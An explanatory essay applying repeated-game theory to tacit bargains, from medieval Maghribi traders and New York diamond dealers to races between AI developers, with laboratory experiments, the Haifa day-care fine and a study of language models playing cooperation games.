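At δ = 0.8, the first term is 4. If q = 0.5, s = 0.6 and v = 10, the group can deter any breach worth up to 12. If the group's information gets worse and q falls to 0.2, the limit drops to 4.8.

The limit drops to the same level if q stays at 0.5 and v falls from 10 to 4, as it might for a member who has found customers elsewhere. His neighbours watch him as closely as before, and just as many would shun him, but being shunned matters less to him. Even certain detection would raise the limit only to 9.6. If he no longer needs the group at all, v is zero and a boycott cannot deter him. The most successful members often have the best prospects elsewhere, and they may also handle the largest deals, so g can be rising for the same people whose v is falling.

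Online markets have a related weakness, because a cheat can leave and come back under a new name. The cheat then loses only the difference between an established member's prospects and a newcomer's. Wolitzky describes work by Friedman and Resnick on giving newcomers worse terms for a while, which makes an established name worth keeping.

### Who hears, and who joins in

The test assumes that everyone joins a boycott at once, but news takes time to spread and travels through people who know one another. Suppose a trader has five partners, each worth 2 a year to him, and any partner he cheats is certain to find out. If the partners never talk, he loses only the victim's business, worth 8 in total at δ = 0.8. If the victim tells a second partner a year later, who tells a third a year after that, and so on, he loses 26.9. If all five know one another and stop trading with him together, he loses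 40.

Wolitzky's survey covers two models of this kind. In his own, a member can be induced to contribute more the sooner word of a breach would reach the people whose contributions he enjoys, so better connected members can sustain higher contributions. Ali and Miller found that when each person can have only a limited number of partners, cooperation does best in tight cliques where everyone deals with everyone else. Harsher punishment is not always more effective, because someone who has seen a breach may gain nothing by telling others if the breach ends cooperation for good. Temporary ostracism can give people a reason to report honestly.

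People who join a boycott also give something up. A website that blocks an AI company's crawler, for example, loses any visitors the company might have sent. A cheat can exploit this by bribing people not to join. Wolitzky reports a study by Karlan and colleagues that allowed for such bribes and looked at informal loans in two shantytowns in Lima. Suppose a friend vouches for a borrower, and the borrower defaults. The friend is supposed to drop the borrower or else lose the lender's friendship, but the borrower can compensate him for that loss. The friend's threat to drop the borrower therefore deters default only up to the value of the weaker of the two friendships. In the survey data, how much a chain of friends helped someone borrow depended largely on the weakest friendship in the chain.

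Punishing a defector gets harder as a group grows. *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (Dixit, 2003) models traders at different distances from one another. Distant trades offer larger gains, but people mostly meet their neighbours, and news of cheating mostly stays local. A trader who cheats someone far away is therefore unlikely to meet anyone who has heard about it. Traders stay honest at every distance without outside enforcement only if the world is small enough. Once it grows past that size, the range of honest trade is likely to shrink. In the boycott test, growth raises v because there are more people worth dealing with, but it lowers q. If v doubles to 20 while q falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the limit falls from 12 to 9.6.

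### Community or specialist enforcers

Large societies usually hand punishment to police, courts or other specialists. Dixit found that paying for outside enforcement is worthwhile only in a large enough world, and that people there may still end up no better off than in a small community that governs itself. Specialists also need a reason to do their job. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) assume that enforcers benefit from other people's cooperation. An enforcer who fails to punish a cheat loses that benefit, because everybody then stops cooperating.

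Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that when enforcers are effective enough at punishing cheats, things get worse if the community also responds to cheating by withdrawing its cooperation. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 a year to an enforcer whose discount factor is 0.8. He will spend up to 40 on punishing a cheat if cooperation then carries on as normal. If the community stops cooperating for two years whatever he does, punishing the cheat protects only the cooperation after that, which is worth 25.6 to him, so he will spend less. The best arrangement is a single punishment by the enforcer and an immediate return to normal, with the community withdrawing cooperation only if the enforcer fails to punish. This also makes accidental feuds less likely, since cooperation collapses only if both a member and the enforcer make a mistake. Where enforcers are weaker, it is best to combine their punishment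 with ostracism of the cheat, or with a period in which the cheat has to contribute extra.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known and most disputed historical example of a boycott comes from the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the western part of the Muslim world who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Old Cairo might have an agent in Palermo sell his goods, and the agent could report a lower price than he got and keep the difference. Avner Greif's *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) argues from the traders' surviving letters that they dealt with this by forming a coalition whose members hired only each other as agents and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. Greif's theory also explains why merchants would join the boycott even if ignoring it carried no penalty. An agent who has never cheated has more future work to lose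 than a known cheat, so he will stay honest for lower pay, which makes him cheaper to hire.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reexamined the letters and found no such coalition. The traders registered partnerships in court and sued over debts. They also went into business with Muslims and Christians, whom a boycott by Maghribis alone could hardly have restrained. News also travelled slowly. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died.

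The two readings are far apart on the case of Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem. Greif wrote that after Abun was accused of embezzlement, merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with him until he paid compensation. Edwards and Ogilvie printed Abun's letter in full. In it he complains of rumours about money he had taken from an unnamed Maghribi, but he mentions only one correspondent who had gone silent, in Old Cairo, and he doesn't mention compensation there or in his later letters. Within four years the two men were doing business again. Edwards and Ogilvie thought that cases like this showed ordinary gossip among a few associates, of the kind American businessmen also used in the 1960s.

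In *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, Greif (2008) replied with a count of all the available documents. Less than 1% of their content concerned legal activity of any kind, and most of that was compulsory business unrelated to trade. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because merchants had little reason to discuss a routine deed in a letter, and people seldom need to use a court they expect to work. A boycott that people expect to work is also seldom needed, so a shortage of clear examples doesn't settle the matter for Edwards and Ogilvie either.

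The positions have since moved somewhat closer. In the version they published in 2012, Edwards and Ogilvie accepted that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, maintained that reputation across the whole group was particularly important to the Maghribis, while their Genoese rivals relied more on courts and on reputation between pairs of traders. Goldberg (2012), in a book on the same merchants, describes them using both gossip and legal mechanisms.

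A partial web would fit the boycott test fairly well. If only a fifth of the members join the boycott, with q = 0.5 and v = 10, the limit is 4. If the news takes two extra years to travel, the limit falls to about 2.6. Such a boycott could stop an agent from shaving a little off a price, but probably not from stealing a cargo. A merchant would want a deed and a court to protect against that.

### New York's diamond dealers

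Diamond dealers in New York had a much better chance of making a boycott work, since they traded in a few blocks of Manhattan and had written rules. Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes how they sold valuable stones on credit and closed deals by word of mouth. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club agreed to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of the courts. The arbitrators kept a case secret as long as the loser paid. If he didn't, the club posted his name and picture, and so did diamond exchanges in other countries. Like the merchants' judge, the club published only unpaid debts, so a dealer who had lost a case had a strong reason to pay. Many dealers were Orthodox Jews, who also risked their standing in their own community if they didn't pay. By Bernstein's account, the trade was already coming to depend less on such ties and more on organised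 ways of spreading information.

Barak Richman (2017) explained in *Stateless Commerce* why the system later weakened. De Beers lost much of its long-held control over the supply of rough stones, cutting and polishing moved to India, and online sellers reduced the margins of the dealers in between. A New York dealer's good name now brought him less future business. With q and s both at 0.9, a dealer who expects 10 a year from the trade has 32.4 to lose, and one who expects 3 has 9.7 to lose. The club still hears about a default just as quickly, its members are just as willing to shun the defaulter, and a parcel of stones on credit can be as valuable as ever.

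Richman also stressed the role of families. An elderly dealer with no future deals to protect could still want to pass a good name on to his children. If they choose another career, he loses that reason to cooperate in his last deals.

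## How AI changes the payoffs in theory

New York's diamond club kept catching defaulters after membership was no longer worth much. AI could similarly weaken a tacit bargain by making one party need the other less. It could also increase the gain from cheating, shorten the time the parties expect to deal with each other, and make breaches easier or harder to detect. But it could strengthen the bargain if a breakdown would be disastrous for both parties, since both would have more reason to avoid it.

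### A larger prize, a better fallback and a shorter future

Suppose two AI developers have the ranchers' payoffs and a discount factor of 0.8, and have tacitly agreed not to build a stronger model. T is what one of them earns by building it anyway, until the other responds, and the agreement holds until T passes 11. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what a company might gain by being first: a larger market share, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers.

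That limit assumes that the cheat's advantage disappears as soon as the rival responds. A lead in AI may last longer. If a head start leaves the cheat with 2 a season after the break instead of 1, the limit on T falls from 11 to 7. But Askell and colleagues accepted that latecomers often do better than pioneers, because they can use the pioneer's research and see what customers want. If that is true of AI, T may be no higher than R, so nobody would be tempted to cheat.

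A party's fallback, P, improves when AI supplies what its partner used to supply, and the bargain fails once P passes 2.5. An AI company that has already copied a website's archive loses less if the site blocks it. A developer whose own models are good at finding security flaws needs its rivals' warnings less.

In the bargain over restraint, the payoff when everyone races (P) may be higher from the start than the payoff when everyone holds back (R). *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of this kind. In one round, two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each, and two who both develop safely get 1 each. Over the whole race, unsafe play brings 68 and safe play 59 if unsafe players don't risk losing everything. Once that risk passes about 13%, both do better if both play safe, and the game becomes a dilemma.

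The breakdown chance, h, rises if one side might soon win outright. Askell and colleagues noted that a sudden leap in AI could put one company years ahead of the rest, and that very rapid progress would make the game more like one played only once. With the ranchers' payoffs, cooperation fails once the chance of a decisive win exceeds 0.375 per season.

The result depends heavily on how long a season is. Suppose a season is a year and the chance of a decisive win is 40% a year, just above that limit. If the developers can notice a breach and respond within three months, the effective discount factor goes from 0.48 a year to about 0.83 a quarter. The bargain then holds easily, provided that three months of cheating brings only a quarter of a year's gain. The yearly chance of a decisive win is unchanged, but a developer that cheats has much less time to profit before the other side reacts.

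There may also be no decisive win. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, pointed out that rivals can copy, steal or independently rediscover AI capabilities, so even a large lead may be temporary. Nobody knows in advance who will win, either. Both points make racing less attractive, but uncertainty about the winner won't deter a company that is confident of winning.

### Breaches that come to light late

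AI can make detection easier, since software can search through server logs or code that no person would have time to read. It can also make detection harder, because a developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and its rivals see only the release.

With the detection chance q, others either notice a breach straight away or miss it. Suppose instead that they always find out, but late. The cheater gets 5 a season until then and 1 a season afterwards. If the breach stays hidden for three seasons, cheating is worth about 14.8 in total, slightly less than the 15 from honesty. If it stays hidden for four, cheating is worth 16.8, so one extra season of secrecy can end a bargain even when discovery is certain.

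### A disaster that both sides share

Mutual defection only leaves the ranchers worse off, but for two AI developers it might mean one of them losing control of a dangerous system, which would harm both. If that lowers P from 1 to −3, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 2/8, or 0.25. At a discount factor of 0.8, cooperation can then last with a breakdown chance of up to about 0.69 a season, up from 0.375.

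The worst that can happen to a company that cares only about its own profits is to lose them all, so its P cannot fall below zero. Its threshold therefore stays at 0.4 or more, and the bargain fails once h passes 0.5. P can reach −3 only if the people in charge also care about something else, such as their own lives or the harm to everyone else.

The calculation also assumes that a developer would start racing if its rival did. If disaster strikes only when both race, S is still 0, and a developer whose rival has cheated is better off tolerating it than racing and getting −3. Its threat to race is then hard to believe, and a bold rival can race alone. The threat is more believable if one racer is enough to cause the disaster, because the developer that waits then suffers the disaster without any of the profits, so S might be −4, below P.

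But if one racer is enough to create the danger, the cheat faces it too, so T should fall. If T falls below R, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma but a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to race if the other races. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argued that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. Each side then has a self-interested reason to hold back, but only if it expects the other to do the same.

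All of this depends on what the parties believe. Suppose h is 0.5, so that the effective discount factor is 0.4. A developer that expects disaster has a threshold of 0.25 and would keep the bargain. A sceptic who thinks P is still 1 has a threshold of 0.5 and would cheat, and if the first developer sees this coming, it may race as well. If the sceptic gave disaster a one-in-four chance, its expected P would fall to 0 and its threshold to 0.4, just low enough for it to keep the bargain.

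*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend on how bad they think losing control would be. If both think it would be very bad, both pause. If both think it would be less bad than losing the race, both race. For some beliefs in between, both would pause if they trusted each other. For others, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the state behind races because this is its chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues offered expert statements and opinion polls as evidence that people increasingly fear such a disaster. That is some reason for hope, but a bargain between developers depends on what a small number of executives and officials believe, and most polls do not cover them.

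### How much trust a bargain needs

Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, low exposure to a cheat, little advantage from cheating, and a large shared loss if everybody defects. The last four concern R, S, T and P. Trust is p, the probability that the other side will cooperate. A company should cooperate when

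pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Cooperating is never the better choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but it can be over repeated dealings. Suppose a developer's rival either races from the start or plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until the developer races and then races in every later season. Against a grim-trigger rival, cooperating is worth 15 and racing is worth 9. Against a racer, a developer that cooperates in the first season and then races gets 4, and one that races from the start gets 5. Cooperating is therefore the better choice if the chance that the rival plays grim trigger is more than one in seven.

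Any one of the following changes raises the trust required from 14% to 50%:

| Term | Change | How AI might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| T | From 5 to 10 | Being ahead becomes more profitable |
| P | From 1 to 2 | Each side can manage better without the other |
| S | From 0 to −5 | A developer that waits may never catch up |
| h | From 0 to 0.25 | One side may soon win outright |

The self-enforcement condition still holds under each of these changes, and it does not depend on S. Two developers who already trust each other could carry on as before, but two who have yet to start cooperating would find it much harder to begin. A shared disaster makes it easier to begin. With P at −3 and S at −4, a developer needs only about 4% confidence that its rival will cooperate.

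Askell and colleagues added that when a company shows it trusts another, it gives the other a reason to trust it back, and when it visibly withdraws that trust, it gives the other a reason to do the same. They also warned that real companies can invest in safety by degrees, or neglect it without meaning to, so it is often unclear whether anyone has defected.

### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early model of an AI race. Several teams compete once to build the first powerful AI, so the model leaves out repeated dealings. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model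 also includes enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a team minds another team's success.

Suppose two teams have a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. If their enmity stays at 1 but both teams know both capabilities, the risk rises to two-thirds, because a team with a close rival chooses less safety.

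*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents another one-shot model in which more firms raise the risk. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects the technology to do it more harm than good. No single firm can do much to prevent a disaster, and a firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning but still suffer from a disaster that another firm caused.

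One-shot models leave no room for retaliation, so they cannot show whether the threat of it would make rivals keep a bargain. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, a team uses information to judge how hard it has to push, while in a continuing relationship it can also use information to detect when its rival has broken the bargain.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled such a relationship in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill (0) to full speed (1), while safety research advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no risk until the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, after which a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means moving together at the speed of safety research, and racing means going at full speed.

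Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 for each unit of its own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 for each unit of its rival's, and safety research moves at half the speed of racing. If both firms race instead of pacing themselves to safety research, their profits grow faster by 0.5. If racing brings a disaster rate below 0.5, pacing for good cannot be an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not, because even a firm whose rival is racing would gain by slowing down for a while. If safety research moves at 0.9 of full speed, the two boundaries drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth by holding back.

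In the middle range, firms can end up racing even though both would prefer to pace. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down first and racing later. That small difference is enough to deter the firm from slowing down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh also looked at grim trigger. The strategy sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing, as long as the risk is not so high that the threat to race stops being credible. The ranchers face a stricter condition because they also have to resist the temptation payoff, T. Each firm sees the other speed up and responds at once, so a firm that cheats has no time to profit. If the firms can hide new models for a while before deploying them, the temptation returns, and at intermediate levels of risk pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg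 and Koh suggested that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, follow their internal work.

Faster detection doesn't always help, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can never restart, and neither firm is sure that the other is rational enough to stop. If they have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by continuing until it sees the other stop. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

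Dasdan's trigger result, from a paper first released in December 2025, extends the self-enforcement condition that includes a chance of detection to any number of parties. It assumes no false alarms and no outside penalties. It does not cover partial or temporary cooperation, so the parties may still do better than all-out defection when the condition fails. Dasdan did not measure the discount factors or detection chances for AI development. Earlier versions of the paper presented lasting failure to cooperate as part of the main theorem, but the November 2026 revision treats it only as a hypothesis.

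### When one side no longer needs the other

In all these race models, each side still gains if the other holds back. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, considers a powerful party that stops needing other people's cooperation. The name plays on the resource curse, the idea that a government with plenty of oil money depends less on its citizens' taxes and so has less reason to educate or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect AI that can do most jobs to have a similar effect on the states and companies that control it.

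In the notation used here, the state's P rises. The state used to need its citizens' work and taxes, so it did much worse without their cooperation. Once P is higher than R, the state would be better off without the bargain, and no amount of patience can sustain it. The citizens' payoffs may not have changed. They can still go on strike, but a strike no longer does the state much harm.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run. If AI gradually replaces human workers, officials and artists, people could lose influence over all three at once, and a loss in one area could speed up losses in the others. For instance, companies that employ few people might lobby for laws that suit them. This could happen without any AI seizing power or anyone breaking a promise,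 so the bargain would fade rather than end through cheating.

There are several objections to this. Oil has not had the same effect everywhere. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens kept their influence over the state. People can also vote and protest, so their cooperation is worth more than the work they do. Competition between AI suppliers might pass most of the gains on to customers instead of leaving them with a few owners. Dasdan cites the economist David Autor's finding that automation has so far created new tasks for people as well as taking old ones away. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) lists another obstacle, workers' tacit knowledge that nobody has written down.

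Most of these objections are about how far and how fast P will rise. Autor's point is weaker than it looks, because it is based on machines that could do some tasks but not most of them. Norway's example is more encouraging, but only for countries whose institutions are strong before the change. Governments might use AI for policing, which would also make protest less effective.

### Developers and their own staff

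AI developers may be among the first employers to face this problem, because their products can do more and more of the work of building the next ones. A researcher's contract covers pay and duties, but usually not how far the company will listen when staff think a model is unsafe, or whether it will stick to the purpose for which many of them joined. Staff offer effort, loyalty and discretion in return. If the company ignores them, they can leave for a rival or complain in public.

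The boycott test shows roughly how much that threat can deter. With the same numbers as before (cooperation worth 10 a year to the company, a 50% chance of detection, and 60% of the staff ready to leave), the staff can deter any breach worth up to 12. If AI takes over most of their work and their cooperation is worth only 2 a year, the limit falls to 2.4. If fewer people work on the research, fewer can notice a breach, and halving the chance of detection lowers the limit further, to 1.2.

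Staff may also have less reason to keep the bargain. People who expect AI to replace them within a year or two see little future with the company, so they have less reason to turn down a rival's offer or keep a secret. This is the problem of a known last round, and it can start well before any job disappears.

AI could also strengthen the bargain for a time. If it raises the company's payoff without its current staff to 2.6 and changes nothing else, the company's side of the bargain fails, as the ranchers' did. But if AI also makes the staff much more productive, so that R rises to 6 and T to 8, the threshold is only 0.37. Whether AI helps the company more with its staff or without them may differ between groups of staff. The podcast with Drago discusses "pyramid replacement", in which a firm automates its most junior jobs first and works upwards. Senior researchers could then gain influence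 while junior ones lose it, and a threat to leave together would be harder to organise.

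## Experiments on cooperation and changed incentives

The thresholds so far come from calculations about imaginary ranchers and simplified AI companies. Experimenters have tested such calculations by paying people to play repeated games and observing how they behave when they expect fewer future rounds or cheating becomes more profitable.

### Repeated games in the laboratory

Experimenters usually imitate a relationship with no fixed end by ending the game at random. After each round, a computer continues the game with a probability that every player knows. This probability serves as δ. When a game ends, the players start a new one with new partners.

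Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the data from 15 papers that used this method with the prisoner's dilemma. The pool covers 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. From it they estimated how many players would cooperate in the opening round of a game with payoffs equivalent to T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, for which the threshold is 0.33:

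| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly react to how long a relationship is likely to last. Experimenters in the 1970s and 1980s had each person play only one game per condition, and they found only a modest effect. With practice, people learn to defect when the relationship will probably end soon and to cooperate when it will probably last.

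Meeting the threshold makes cooperation more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Across the whole pool, 49% of players cooperated in the first round of their seventh game when δ met the threshold, compared with 14% when it didn't. In the middle row of the table, δ is well above the threshold, yet only half of the players cooperated.

Much of the gap comes from S, which the threshold doesn't include. In one treatment, 20 people played with a δ of 0.75 and payoffs equivalent to the ranchers' T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, but with S = −15. The threshold was still 0.5, but very few cooperated. In another treatment, δ was 0.875, T was equivalent to about 3.7 and S to about 0.3, and 86% opened with cooperation.

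Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also applied a stricter test, a version of the earlier calculation on trust between AI developers. Grim trigger must be the better choice even if the partner is equally likely to play it or to defect in every round. For the ranchers, this raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.6, or to 0.9 with S at −15. But even where δ passed this test, only 56% of players opened with cooperation in the seventh game and 63% in the fifteenth. High rates appeared only where cooperation was worth trying even with a partner who would probably defect. If a change within a relationship works like a difference between groups of players, a bargain can break down well before the self-enforcement condition fails.

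Other parts of the theory did better. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed, known length. People cooperated about four times as often with a δ of 0.75 as in a single round, and they cooperated more when the end was random than when they knew it, even if both kinds of game had the same average length. In games of known length, people typically start out cooperating and stop near the end, so backward reasoning from the last round only partly predicts their behavior. They also punish much as the theory assumes. In most treatments, three strategies accounted for the majority of play: always defecting, grim trigger, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

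### Strangers and punishment

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, tested Kandori's contagion, in which anyone who meets a defector starts defecting too. They put 160 Purdue University students into groups of four. In each round, the computer paired group members at random to play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 30, R = 25, P = 10 and S = 5. Each student played five games, always with new people, and with a δ of 0.95 a game lasted 20 rounds on average. Contagion could sustain full cooperation at any δ above about 0.44, well below the value used in the experiment.

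| What members could see or do | Share of cooperative choices |
|---|---|
| See only their own partner's choice, without a name | 59.5% |
| Also see everyone's choices, without names | 58.6% |
| See only their partner's choice, but pay 5 points to take 10 from the partner | 74.2% |
| See everyone's choices, with identifying numbers | 81.5% |

Knowing that somebody in the group had cheated didn't help unless members also knew who it was. Even with full records, the students mostly punished those who had cheated them personally and paid little attention to how a partner had treated others, whereas a boycott requires members to punish people who cheated someone else.

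More surprisingly, cooperators who met a defector paid to punish 58% of the time. A selfish player should never do this, because it costs 5 points and can't build a reputation for toughness in an anonymous group. Deterrence explains only a small part of the resulting rise in cooperation. Most of it came from the punishers, who cooperated in the next round 75.5% of the time, compared with 46.7% for victims who had not punished. After fining the defector, they were less inclined to retaliate against the next stranger, so defection spread more slowly. Cooperation rose by about 15 percentage points, but the students' gains from it rose by only about 6 points, because each fine cost both players money.

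Cooperation among strangers depends heavily on group size. When Camera and Casari ran the first, most anonymous version with groups of 14, only 23.6% of choices were cooperative overall, compared with 55% in the first round. Those groups played a single game, so they had less chance to learn. In *Strategies of cooperation and punishment among students and clerical workers*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari gave both groups the same task and found that the students cooperated more, which suggests that the rates above are too high for people in general. The option to punish raised cooperation in both groups.

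### Moving from one set of incentives to another

The pooled experiments keep payoffs fixed for as long as a pair plays, so the best evidence on change comes from people who learn to play under one set of incentives and then face another. Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel ran such an experiment with a δ of 0.75. Under the first payoffs, the threshold was 0.29. They then changed the payoffs so that steady cooperation could no longer be an equilibrium, though taking turns at cheating still could. Dal Bó and Fréchette report in their survey that cooperation dropped quickly and by a lot. A few pairs seem to have tried taking turns, but too few people were still cooperating to tell.

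Without a visible change in the rules, people adjust more slowly. In the pooled data, 34% of players opened their first game with cooperation even where it could not be an equilibrium, and that share took several games to fall to 14%. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found the same decline towards low levels. Players were also 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their last partner had done so, even though the new partner was probably a different person. A previous game of 15 rounds instead of 5 added another 6 points, although chance alone had decided its length.

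In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tested directly for this carry-over. In two experiments at a Harvard laboratory in 2012, they assigned each session to a friendly or a hostile environment. Everyone played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, for about 50 rounds in the first experiment and about 40 in the second. In the friendly environment, δ was 7/8 and the payoffs were T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, so a player who cheated gained 1 and risked 21 in future earnings. In the hostile one, δ was 1/8 and T was 6, so a player who cheated gained 2 and risked about 0.4. The hostile group started with more money, so the two groups finished this stage with fairly similar earnings.

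Everyone then played single-round games with real money, in which generosity could bring no future reward. In the first experiment, with 96 people, those from the friendly environment gave more, even in a game where one player decides how much to give a passive recipient. In the second, with 122 people, they were also more willing to pay to punish someone who had treated a third person selfishly. They also reported more trust in people generally. Less than an hour under good or bad incentives changed how people behaved after those incentives were gone.

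Habit can therefore keep people in a bargain for a while after it stops benefiting them, and it can also keep them from starting a beneficial one. But the effect was much weaker among participants who did well on a test of resisting quick, intuitive answers. A company that employs analysts to work out its interests may be less bound by habit than an undergraduate. The single-round games also came straight after the repeated ones, so the experiments don't show how long the habit lasts.

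### The day-care fine

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) report a well-known field experiment on a changed incentive at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, and a teacher had to stay behind. No contract set a penalty for this, so the arrangement depended on the parents' consideration and on what they thought the centre might do if they were late.

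For the first four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini only counted late parents at ten day-care centres. Then six of the centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for anyone more than ten minutes late, while the other four had no fine. The number of late parents in the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at nearly twice its earlier level, even though lateness now cost more. After twelve weeks the centres dropped the fine, but parents kept coming late as often as they had under it.

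One explanation, which gave the paper its title, is that the fine turned a favour into a purchase. A parent who used to feel guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now pay for the extra time. Economists call this crowding out, meaning that a payment or penalty weakens people's existing motives. Suppose lateness is worth g to a parent, guilt deters the parent as much as a fine of c would, and the actual fine is f. Before the fine, the parent comes late if g is greater than c. If the fine removes the guilt, the parent comes late if g is greater than f. A small fine that replaces a strong sense of obligation therefore makes lateness more attractive.

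The other explanation doesn't require a change in parents' morals. Parents did not know what a centre would do to someone who was always late, and some may have feared losing their place. When the fine was introduced, they learned that the penalty was 10 shekels. Both explanations fit the fact that removing the fine didn't help, since parents would still remember the price and what they had learned about the centre. But the two explanations call for different remedies. If parents had stopped fearing the centre, it could threaten something worse, but if they had stopped feeling obliged to be on time, it would have to win back their goodwill, which a harsher threat might make harder.

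This study provides limited evidence. It covers ten centres in one city, and parents at the same centre probably influenced one another, so it has far fewer independent observations than parents. The centres tried only one fine, which was small. By the reasoning above, a fine that deterred parents more than the guilt it replaced would have reduced lateness. The follow-up lasted only a few weeks after the fine ended, long enough to rule out a quick recovery but not a slow one.

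*Is a Fine Still a Price?* retested the idea by giving written scenarios to people recruited through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Their answers record what they expect they would do, and are poor evidence on whether an old habit returns once a price is removed, because the respondents never had the habit.

The day-care study is still closely relevant to tacit bargains, because one side changed the terms of an existing relationship. It also shows a danger that the formulas miss, since the penalty itself seems to have changed what the parents thought they owed. The centres in Haifa had no better alternative than before, whereas the firm in Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model breaks its informal promises because a better written contract gives it a better fallback. A website that starts charging AI companies for each page they copy could similarly change what those companies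 think they owe, if any of them had been holding back out of a sense of obligation.

### Language models as players

Companies increasingly let AI agents negotiate and trade for them, so it matters whether the models respond to incentives as people do. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning as two: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and the two versions of Gemini. The models, each instructed to earn as many points as possible for itself, played one another in four games in which selfish choices hurt the group. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the other player got 0.

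In a single round with no added arrangement, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, nearly always defected. The researchers then added four kinds of arrangement. Under repetition, the same players met again with a δ of 0.8 and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round but could see one another's records. Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a third party that followed a published rule, such as cooperating only if every player had done the same. Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on each player's actions. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

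On the scale below, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which the models that earn more become more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.321 | not measured |
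| Reputation, with the records of the partner's past partners too | 0.227 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

All of these arrangements can support full cooperation in theory, but in practice their results differed widely. The two best ones depend on a trusted third party or an enforceable payment, which a tacit bargain lacks. Reputation came last, whereas Camera and Casari's students had cooperated most when they could see named records. The models cooperated even less with a partner who had just cooperated with someone else than with one who had no record. The near-perfect scores after selection come from the models that survived, so they are little evidence of what would happen in a market where weak and strong models mix.

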